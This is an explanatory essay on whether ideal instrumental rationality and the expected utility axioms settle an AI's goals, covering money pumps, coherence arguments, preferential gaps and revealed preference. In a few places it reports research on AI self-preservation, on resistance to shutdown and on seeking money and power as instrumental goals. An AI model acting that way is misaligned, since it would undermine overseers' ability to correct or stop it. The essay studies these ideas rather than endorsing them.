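# Why ideal instrumental rationality leaves the content of AI goals unsettled

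## What are instrumental rationality, coherence and expected utility?

Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. A traveller who books a flight to reach Alaska is being instrumentally rational, and so is a chess player who gives up a pawn to win the game. Decision theorists have an exact account of this reasoning, called expected utility theory. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have traditionally expected advanced systems to behave as that theory prescribes. If they are right, and a machine one day reasons perfectly about means, would that reasoning also determine its goals?

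In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and fly equally well in both cases. Levine adds that a friendly goal is not enough either, because a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address will set the pizza down in traffic. An agent is anything that acts on goals and beliefs. What it does depends on what it wants, what it believes, and how well it turns those goals and beliefs into action, which is the part that instrumental rationality concerns.

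Philosophers call the things an agent values for their own sakes its final goals. The agent pursues everything else as a means to them. Some means serve nearly any final goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that a machine must exist to fetch coffee or make paperclips, so self-preservation is useful for either goal. An observer can therefore predict something about a rational agent's means without knowing its final goals, but cannot infer the final goals from those means. An agent that guards its power supply might be pursuing coffee, paperclips or almost anything else. The general claim, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people will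 build.

### Coherence and good reasons

Calling a person "rational" can mean that their attitudes fit together or that they have good reason for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that he will start it if and only if he forms the intention to press a certain button, so he forms that intention. His desire, belief and intention fit together perfectly. He would be less coherent if he kept the same desire and belief but did not form the intention.

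Whether he ought to press the button depends on which theory of reasons is correct. On a desire-based theory, people ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present desires, taken as a whole, so he ought to press it. On a value-based theory, the ends a person ought to pursue depend on what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, so presumably he ought not to. The case therefore does not prove that acting coherently can differ from acting on good reasons, but anyone who denies that they can differ must accept that he ought to press the button.

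In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip call coherence among a person's attitudes "structural" rationality and responding to reasons "substantive" rationality. They adapt a case from Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo's attitudes are plainly incoherent, whatever one thinks of the killing. But if that gave Jo a strong reason to use a cleaver, anyone could create reasons to commit an atrocity by adopting a suitable aim. Darwall replies that the fault is only one of coherence and doesn't affect what Jo has reason to do. Jo could also resolve it by giving up the intention to kill Jay.

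Some philosophers, including Kiesewetter, don't draw a sharp line between coherence and responding to reasons. They think incoherence comes down to a guaranteed failure to respond to reasons, because at least one of the clashing attitudes must lack support whatever the facts are. Even on that view, attitudes that don't clash may all lack support, as the madman's might.

### The axioms and the theorem

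Decision theorists make coherence exact by stating it as axioms about preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the result a "minimal account of rationality", which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A ≽ B means the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

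The things the agent compares are lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
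2. Transitivity: rankings carry over. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: every middling option has its price in risk. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.
4. Independence: a shared component makes no difference. For any C, and any p greater than 0 and at most 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Each of these axioms can be questioned. Completeness looks like a demanding assumption when the options are very different, such as making two more people literate and having two more people live to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money (the "money pump"). Continuity strikes many people as false when they imagine risking their life for ten dollars, though the same people would cross a street, at some small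 risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The most famous counterexample is to independence, and it comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw among 100 tickets. In the first choice, a person can take 2,400 dollars for certain or a gamble that pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. In the second choice, one option pays 2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest. Here many people choose the 2,500. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those 66 pay the same whichever option the person takes. Independence therefore allows either pick, but requires the same one both times. Many sensible people violate it, and decision theorists still disagree about whether those people are making a mistake or the axiom is wrong.

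Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Here EU is expected utility, the average of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery L with outcomes o₁ to oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

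A result of this form is called a representation theorem. It means that the agent's preferences are what they would be if it calculated such a sum, whether or not it does.

The theorem also connects coherence with means and ends. An action is in effect a lottery over outcomes, so an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility picks the means that serves its ends best on average. Consistent preferences and good choice of means then seem to be the same requirement. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's ends.

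The utility numbers come from the agent's own attitude to risk. In the encyclopedia's example, a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. We then offer a lottery between those two cities and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 0.75. If we had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4. This new function, u' = 4u + 1, describes the same person equally well.

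In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does u' = au + b for any b and any a greater than 0 (a "positive affine transformation"), and no other function does. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of u' for any lottery L is a·EU(L) + b, which leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. The holiday example illustrates why no other function works, since only the two numbers at the ends of the scale were free choices and indifference fixed the third. Temperature scales also have a conventional zero and a conventional unit. We can meaningfully ask whether the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is larger than the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, but not whether Cardiff is "twice as good". The numbers also don't allow comparison between people, because two tourists with identical utilities might feel very differently about Cardiff, one loving it and the other finding it only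 the least bad option.

In the modern theory, preference is the basic notion and utility is derived from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains. Utility in this sense is not something an agent tries to get, like pleasure, which is what many older economists meant by the word. Telling an AI to maximise expected utility therefore can't give it a purpose, because there is no utility function to maximise until the AI has preferences for it to represent.

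### Two agents with opposite goals

For example, two AI agents might each have to decide what to do with a disused plot of land, which could become a garden, a factory or bare ground. Agent G gives the garden a utility of 1, the factory 0.6 and bare ground 0. Agent F's utility for each outcome is 1 minus G's. Each must choose between lottery L, with equal chances of a garden and bare ground, and lottery M, with a 90% chance of the factory and a 10% chance of bare ground.

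| | Garden | Factory | Bare ground | EU of L | EU of M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent G | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | M |
| Agent F | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | L |

For G, lottery L is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 and lottery M is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. G takes M, even though M has no chance of producing the garden it likes best, because it values a 90% chance of a factory more than a 50% chance of the garden. For F, L is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 and M is worth 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46, so F takes L. Each maximises its own expected utility, so neither has made a mistake. For every lottery over these outcomes, F's expected utility is 1 minus G's, so whenever G strictly prefers one lottery, F strictly prefers the other. To get F's utility function from G's, we multiply by −1 and add 1. The uniqueness result allows only positive multipliers, so the two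 functions represent different preferences rather than the same preferences on different scales.

The same trick works on any coherent agent, with any number of outcomes. Take a preference ordering that satisfies the four axioms and turn it upside down, so that the new agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when the old one found B at least as good as A. Then go through the axioms:

- Completeness survives, because any two lotteries that the old agent could compare, the new one can compare too.
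- Transitivity survives, because a chain of preferences read from the other end is still a chain.
- Continuity survives, because reversal leaves indifference alone. The mixture that matched the middle option before still matches it, with the best and worst outcomes having changed places.
- Independence survives, because the old agent ranked the two mixtures in the same order as A and B, and reversal flips both rankings together.

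So no argument from these axioms alone can favour a goal over its exact opposite. More generally, by the "if" half of the theorem, any assignment of numbers to outcomes yields preferences that satisfy all four axioms. Tarsney likewise notes that his assumption that his agents maximise expected utility is "compatible with any ranking of final outcomes". It concerns their instrumental rationality and leaves the content of their final goals open.

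The axioms still constrain G's preferences a great deal. Suppose we know only that G prefers the garden to the factory and the factory to bare ground, and that it is indifferent between a certain factory and a lottery with a 60% chance of the garden and a 40% chance of bare ground. The axioms then determine its preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over these three outcomes. Coherence therefore settles the rest of G's preferences once a few are given, but those few have to come from something other than coherence.

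### Three questions about an AI's goals

People who ask what an advanced AI would want may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Which goals an AI will have depends on how developers train it. They train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores the system's actions. Levine notes that such a system often does not end up with reward as its goal, especially when it runs in an environment unlike the one it was trained in. Levine also notes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Bostrom's thesis doesn't help predict an AI's goals either, because it concerns what is possible.

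The axioms are compatible with two positions on whether reason requires particular goals. If the correct theory of reasons is value-based, there may be ends, including G and F, that every agent ought to have. If reason governs only the choice of means, a view usually associated with David Hume, there are no such ends.

Even a complete theory of rational requirement might not settle which goals designers should choose. Levine treats what AI ought to do, and who decides, as questions of philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. Tan and colleagues stress that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that designers fit an AI system to the norms of its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system negotiate those norms.

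The answers can differ. Suppose that reason does require every agent to value gardens. Training might still produce F. Designers who knew all about the value of gardens might also decline to build G, and instead build a system that does what the neighbours vote for, because the plot belongs to the neighbours. People arguing about AI sometimes switch from one question to another without saying so. "A machine that intelligent would surely see that it should be kind" is a prediction that needs two premises the axioms do not contain: that reason requires kindness, and that a machine good at finding means will also have whatever ends reason requires.

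## Must a capable AI maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent satisfies their axioms, but not that any person or machine will satisfy them. Researchers who expect advanced AI to do so usually give a further reason, which is that an agent that violates the axioms will sometimes give up things it values for nothing, and a capable agent will avoid this.

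Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of this argument. Omohundro thought it would be hard to show that an AI that had evolved in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms, and easier to show that disobeying them has a cost. Anything that burns up an agent's resources with no benefit by its own standards is, in Omohundro's terms, a "vulnerability", and an agent without vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, developed the idea, and writers on AI now call arguments of this kind coherence arguments. The usual form has two premises and a conclusion:

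1. An agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility will, in some situations, pursue a dominated strategy. (One strategy dominates another if it turns out better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.)
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents act as if they maximise expected utility.

In support of premise 2, Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this behaviour, because the bird's ancestors did not live among shiny bumpers. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for such weaknesses before anything exposed them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) qualifies this by saying that the AI will want to remove all its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources.

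### How a money pump works

The money pump is the best-known way to show that incoherence is costly. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at 5,000 dollars (contract A). The academic prefers A to an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars (B), and B to an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars (C), because the extra prestige is worth the slightly lower pay. But they prefer C to A, because C pays much more. The dean knows these preferences and charges 20 dollars for each change of contract.

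| Trade | Contract held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $0 |
| A for C | C | $20 |
| C for B | B | $40 |
| B for A | A | $60 |

The academic now has the original contract and 60 dollars less. Ten rounds would cost 600 dollars. Refusing every offer would have left them with the same contract and all their money, so their strategy was dominated.

An obvious reply is that the academic should have foreseen this. If they know that the dean will make exactly these three offers, they can work out what they would do at the last choice and reason back from there, a method called backward induction. They would accept the last trade, so accepting the middle one would leave them with contract A at a total cost of 60 dollars. They would rather stop at C, having paid 20 dollars for a contract they prefer to A.

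Gustafsson answers with a money pump that works on people who plan ahead. The dean first offers to let the academic pay 20 dollars and leave with A. If they refuse, the dean will offer a free exchange of A for B, and if they refuse that too, a free exchange of A for C. They would take C at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. Because they foresee this, their opening choice is between B and paying 20 dollars to keep A. If they prefer A to B by more than 20 dollars, they pay for the contract they already hold.

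A similar money pump works on people who violate independence in the way Allais described. In Yudkowsky's version, they prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they play, and a switch decides whether they play for the certain million or the 90% chance of five million. Before the toss, the two settings amount to a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of five million. If the switch starts at the certain million, they pay a penny to move it. If they then get to play, they pay another penny to move it back.

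Someone with foresight would not pay the first penny, but Gustafsson's method also covers that case. Suppose the switch starts at the five million. They can foresee that they will move it to the certain million if the coin lets them play, so leaving it unlocked gives them a 50% chance of one million. They prefer a 45% chance of five million, so they pay to lock the switch where it already is.

### What the theorems assume

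These examples cover only some of the kinds of incoherence, and premise 1 is about all of them. Yudkowsky says his demonstrations are not proofs and cites established theorems for the general result. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the theorems people usually cite supports premise 1. Three have nothing to do with dominated strategies, and the other two need extra assumptions or concern something else.

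| Theorem | Content | Does it concern dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if an expected utility function represents them | No |
| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem, with different axioms | No |
| Dutch book | An agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability if and only if it would accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss | Yes, but it restricts only beliefs |
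| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, all above zero | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The first three are representation theorems, and they have no bearing on whether an agent that violates the axioms will lose anything.

Dutch book arguments do involve a guaranteed loss. Yudkowsky imagines someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Suppose this person is offered a bet that pays 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but not to have one set of preferences rather than another, or even to have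 preferences that satisfy the axioms.

The theorem Yudkowsky relies on most is the complete class theorem, from the statistician Abraham Wald. It concerns policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. To tell whether one policy dominates another, we compare their results in every possible state of the world, so the theorem applies only to an agent that can already rank all those results. Because the theorem assumes completeness, it can't be used to prove it.

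Defenders of coherence arguments reply that every theorem has assumptions, and that an informal summary can't list them all. It is still significant that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or pursue a dominated strategy. They can also prove a small theorem: if an agent has a price for every exchange, and no series of exchanges can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. That seems a fair answer to the charge that coherence theorems do not exist. But an agent with a price for every exchange can already compare every pair of options, so the reply does not explain why an AI would have complete preferences.

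### Agents with preferential gaps

Suppose an AI manages a charity's budget and is considering three programmes. Programme A would teach 200 people to read, A-minus would teach 199 of them, and B would let 200 other people live to sixty. The AI prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B.

If the AI were indifferent between A and B, it should prefer B when A has one fewer reader. It doesn't, so it has a preferential gap between A and B, and its preferences violate completeness. It may still have to choose between them. It can do so at random, but that does not show that it values them equally.

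There is a money pump for this AI too. It starts with A, and someone offers to exchange A for B, then B for A-minus. The AI's preferences don't rule out either trade. If it accepts both, one fewer person learns to read and nobody gains anything in return.

The AI's preferences allow it to lose out but don't require it to, whereas the academic's preferences required them to pay the dean. Thornley proposes a policy to prevent the AI's loss, which is never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The AI turned down A when it took B, so it refuses A-minus, which is worse than A, and keeps B. This goes against none of its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

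Thornley argues that the policy can never make the AI act against its preferences if the AI knows in advance which trades it will face, can use backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy forbids option Y because the AI prefers A, which it turned down earlier. If the AI prefers Y to another option, X, then by transitivity it also prefers A to X, so the policy forbids X too. The AI therefore never has to choose an allowed option over a forbidden one it prefers.

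The policy might still forbid every option on offer. But an AI that knew what was coming would have kept A, because it would have seen that turning A down could only lead to something worse. An AI without this foresight might still lose out, but we could blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

Gustafsson has a reply to policies of this kind. By the time the AI can choose A-minus, A is no longer available, and Gustafsson thinks that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. The lost chance of A is a sunk cost. If so, choosing A-minus over B can't be irrational, and a cleverer trader can make the AI pay. The trader tells the AI about four offers in advance:

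- It can pay a fee to keep A and end the matter. The fee uses up one reader's place, so this leaves it with A-minus.
- If it refuses, it can pay double the fee to keep A, which leaves it with 198 readers.
- If it refuses again, it can exchange A for B.
- If it refuses that, it can keep A or exchange it for B-minus, under which only 199 people live to sixty.

The AI might accept or refuse the last offer. Refusing B therefore risks ending up with B-minus and can't lead to anything the AI prefers to B, so it would accept B. At the offer before B, it might pay the double fee or wait for B. Refusing the opening offer therefore risks the double fee and can't lead to anything the AI prefers to A-minus. A cautious AI pays the single fee immediately, although it could have kept A for nothing.

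Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. An AI following it will not pay double after refusing the single fee, or take B-minus after refusing B, so it can safely refuse the opening offer. Gustafsson grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to depart from it. He denies that rationality requires this, because he sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan.

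He may be right about rationality, but premise 2 is a prediction about machines. Thornley can resist that prediction as long as an AI could follow the policy, whether or not reason requires it to.

This dispute matters because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the form of independence he needs all assume completeness, though his arguments against circular preferences and Allais's choices do not. If capable AIs can keep their preferential gaps, we can still expect them to avoid circular preferences like the academic's, but we have not shown that they will maximise expected utility.

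### Would an AI fill in its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences put an agent at a disadvantage even if nobody is trying to exploit them. They say the agent can make its preferences more complete, by making a commitment or modifying itself, and will then do better by its original standards.

Suppose, for example, that the charity's AI starts with A-minus and can trade it for B, and then trade B for A. If it refuses every trade across a gap, it keeps A-minus and misses the chance to teach one more person to read. If it instead adopts a ranking that puts A above B and B above A-minus, it makes both trades and ends up with A. Thornley's policy, as stated, would not prevent the loss, because the AI has not turned anything down when it decides to keep A-minus.

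A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that we can expect many real systems made up of several agents to avoid money pumps, but far fewer to take every sure gain. A powerful AI might be one of the few that do take every sure gain. Defenders of this view add that an agent with complete preferences is often simpler than one with gaps in its preferences and a special policy for handling them, so training might be more likely to produce the simpler agent.

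But the AI can get the extra reader without ranking A above B. It can compare whole plans at the start, discard any plan that ends with something worse than another plan would achieve, and follow one of the rest. This rules out staying with A-minus, because making both trades leads to A. The AI may still either stop at B or go on to A, and it need not prefer either. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports this view with theorems and rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that preference gaps lead to dominated strategies.

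A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspects that this only moves the problem to the beginning. The worry, which participants call "trammelling", is that an agent's plans and past choices will restrict it until it behaves as though it had no gaps in its preferences. If the AI picks a plan for its whole future at the outset, the restriction happens all at once. Someone watching it carry out the plan might not be able to tell it from an AI that had preferred the plan's result all along.

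The theorems show that a capable agent can have gaps in its preferences without pursuing dominated strategies, but not that training will produce such an agent, or that the agent would keep those gaps if it could rewrite itself. Both probably depend on how often the gaps put the AI at a disadvantage during training, and on whether its developers were trying to preserve them.

### The price of avoiding exploitation

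Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model how AI will behave, but still rejects both premises of the coherence argument. Bales rejects premise 1 because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and just as much to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller risk. Gustafsson considers this nearly as bad as being pumped, but the person gets a little safety for their penny, so there is no guaranteed loss. Bales thinks an AI designed to promote wellbeing might well behave like this if it regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad.

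A more practical objection to premise 2 is that exploitable agents can do perfectly well. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then circular, even though each director's ranking can be consistent. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because nobody exploits such cycles very often or voting has other advantages.

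An AI's inconsistent preferences also do no harm until someone exploits them, and an exploiter would have to know about them and be able to offer the right trades. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for instance, the exploiter needs access to some. Satisfying the axioms is also a poor defence against most of the ways people take advantage of one another, since even a perfect expected utility maximiser can lose money to a fraudster who lies convincingly.

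Bales also lists three costs of becoming unexploitable:

- Developers could spend the same effort on something else. An AI that trades shares might gain more from understanding the stock market than from having tidier preferences.
- Maximising expected utility over a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any machine can perform. An AI can only approximate it, and closer approximations cost more.
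- An AI with circular preferences may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which its builder regards as paying for the worse option.

Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but adds that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, any remaining inconsistencies in its choices may be too subtle for us to notice, let alone exploit. Bales similarly concedes that an AI might behave like an expected utility maximiser in most of its dealings with humans, even if not everywhere.

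The two premises therefore support only a weaker conclusion. Bales thinks that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, mainly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious danger. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise describes a pressure towards coherence. This pressure may often be too weak to matter. An AI will reform itself in response only if it can detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and if the likely loss is large enough to justify the effort.

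### What this means for an AI's goals

If the argument fails, some capable AIs may have preferential gaps, and their goals will not settle certain choices. The charity's AI might fund B instead of A only because someone offered it the trade. To predict what it will do, we would need to know its habits and the order in which its options arise, as well as its goals. Thornley has proposed giving AI systems preferential gaps on purpose, so that they do not resist being shut down.

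Even if the argument fails, that would not make AI safe. An agent with gaps in its preferences still prefers some outcomes to others, and many of those preferences will give it a use for money and power. The charity's AI would rather teach 200 people to read than 199, so it has a reason to want a larger budget.

If the argument succeeds, capable AIs will act as if they have utility functions, but it leaves open which ones. The academic could stop the dean from exploiting them by reversing any one of their three preferences. Their ranking would then be A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B, and each of these protects their money equally well.

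AI Impacts expects that an agent which becomes more coherent will usually keep preferences close to its original ones. An agent that was indifferent to paying anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on a price of twelve, but it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. On this view, what a coherent AI wants depends mostly on what it wanted before, and so on how people built and trained it. We could not infer those wants from its coherence alone because, as Bales points out, any behaviour fits some utility function.

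## What does coherence reveal about what an agent wants?

If any behaviour fits some utility function, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility might not help us predict what it will do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to coherence arguments in 2018, basing it on a short proof.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

Any policy, however strange, maximises expected utility for some utility function, provided it specifies one action for every situation the agent could reach. One such function assigns utilities to histories, which are complete records of what an agent observes and does. It gives a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy specifies, and utility 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is certain to produce a history with utility 1, whatever chance events occur, so its expected utility is 1. No other policy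 can do better, because no history has a utility above 1. A policy that might depart from this one does worse, because its expected utility is its chance of never departing.

Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches left, then right. There are four possible histories: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. If left-right has utility 1 and the others have utility 0, the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser. So is the academic who paid the dean 60 dollars to end up with the original contract, if that exact series of trades has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the more ordinary case of someone who pays to travel to Paris and then pays again to come home. They finish where they started, with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

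Shah concluded that coherence arguments alone can't show that advanced AI will be dangerous. The systems people worry about have goals in the everyday sense. They steer towards an outcome from many starting points and gather resources on the way, while the twitching robot does neither. Shah does expect people to build AI systems with such goals, because of what people want from AI and how they train it, not because of the axioms.

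The proof works only because utility may depend on every detail of a history. Suppose instead that a robot's utility depends only on which room it is in and how much charge its battery holds, and that it prefers more charge to less. We see it start in the kitchen with 10 units of charge and spend one to move to the hall. On another day it starts in the hall with 10 units and spends one to move to the kitchen. If it was maximising utility both times, then

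u(hall, 9) ≥ u(kitchen, 10) and u(kitchen, 9) ≥ u(hall, 10).

Because it prefers more charge, we also have u(hall, 10) > u(hall, 9) and u(kitchen, 10) > u(kitchen, 9). Putting these together gives

u(hall, 10) > u(hall, 9) ≥ u(kitchen, 10) > u(kitchen, 9) ≥ u(hall, 10),

so u(hall, 10) would have to be greater than itself. No utility function of this kind fits the robot's behaviour, and the claim that it has one is now a claim that evidence can refute.

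The axioms did not supply the restriction, though, because von Neumann and Morgenstern place no limit on what can count as an outcome. It is also not obvious what the limit should be. If utility could depend only on how the world looks at the end, an agent could not prefer a fair trial to an unfair one with the same verdict and the same aftermath, yet many reasonable people have that preference.

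Defenders of coherence arguments reply that training supplies the restriction on what an AI wants. Developers who reward an AI for its results will penalise it for running in circles, so it is unlikely to end up wanting to do so for its own sake. This is plausible, but it adds a premise about how people train AI to the coherence argument.

### Maurice's holidays

Philosophers had already met this problem in a debate about Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations, such as circular ones, are irrational. Anyone who treats the axioms as the whole of rationality is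 a moderate Humean.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Offered a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home. Offered Rome or a mountaineering trip, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to be circular:

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

Maurice denies this. He says that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. These are two different outcomes, so there are four outcomes in all, and his ranking of them has no cycle:

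home (having turned down Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (having turned down mountaineering).

This seems a fair defence, but anyone can use it. In any set of choices between pairs of options, we can describe each option as "this, when that was the alternative". Each outcome then appears in only one choice. A cycle needs at least one outcome to appear in two choices, so there can't be any cycles. If people may always redescribe outcomes like this, transitivity doesn't rule out any set of choices that someone could actually make.

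Broome considers two rules that would prevent this. The first treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is not such a difference, Maurice has only three outcomes and his cycle returns. The second lets Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes but requires him to be indifferent between two of them unless some difference makes a preference rational. He would then have to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, which his ranking puts at the top and the bottom. Either rule makes transitivity constrain preferences again, but only by limiting which differences it is rational to care about. A moderate Humean can't accept that limit, because it makes some preferences irrational in themselves. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme or stop being Humeans.

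The philosopher James Dreier thinks we can resolve this by asking Maurice what he cares about. We can ask him to imagine a choice between mountaineering and a version of staying at home that involves no cowardice. He can never face this choice, because turning down mountaineering is what would make him look like a coward. But if he would prefer staying at home in that imaginary case, his explanation is sincere and his preferences are consistent. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational. Dreier's test requires only that Maurice has this concern about cowardice, not that the concern is sensible.

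One difficulty is knowing which imaginary choices to ask about. Suppose Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves Rome, but she gets homesick there if she could have stayed at home. She distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome but only one way of staying at home, so Dreier's question about staying at home would miss her reason. We would have to ask about every comparison that might matter to her.

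Another defence of moderate Humeanism is that Broome expects decision theory to settle a question outside its scope. On this view, the theory takes a description of a choice as given and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if the three-outcome description of his holidays is complete, but not if the four-outcome description is. The two descriptions can't both be right, but choosing between them requires a separate theory of how to describe decisions.

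In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, most people preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. These preferences are inconsistent only if the people choosing regard being saved and not dying as the same outcome.

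This defence may protect the moderate Humean from Broome's argument, but it leaves open which descriptions are right, and reason might still bear on that. It is also little help to someone watching an unfamiliar agent, who must already know, at least roughly, what the agent cares about to tell whether its choices are consistent.

### Testing an agent's choices

Once we decide what counts as an outcome, we can test an agent's consistency from just a few choices. The economist Sydney Afriat showed how to do this for shoppers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using Afriat's theorem to test and train AI systems.

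If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another costs no more, the first is "revealed preferred" to the second. If a chain of such purchases leads from one basket to another, the basket at the start is also revealed preferred to the one at the end. The shopper satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference if, whenever basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y, they never buy Y when X costs strictly less. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if there is a utility function under which each purchased basket was the best the shopper could afford. The function must depend only on the quantities of the goods and rise as they increase.

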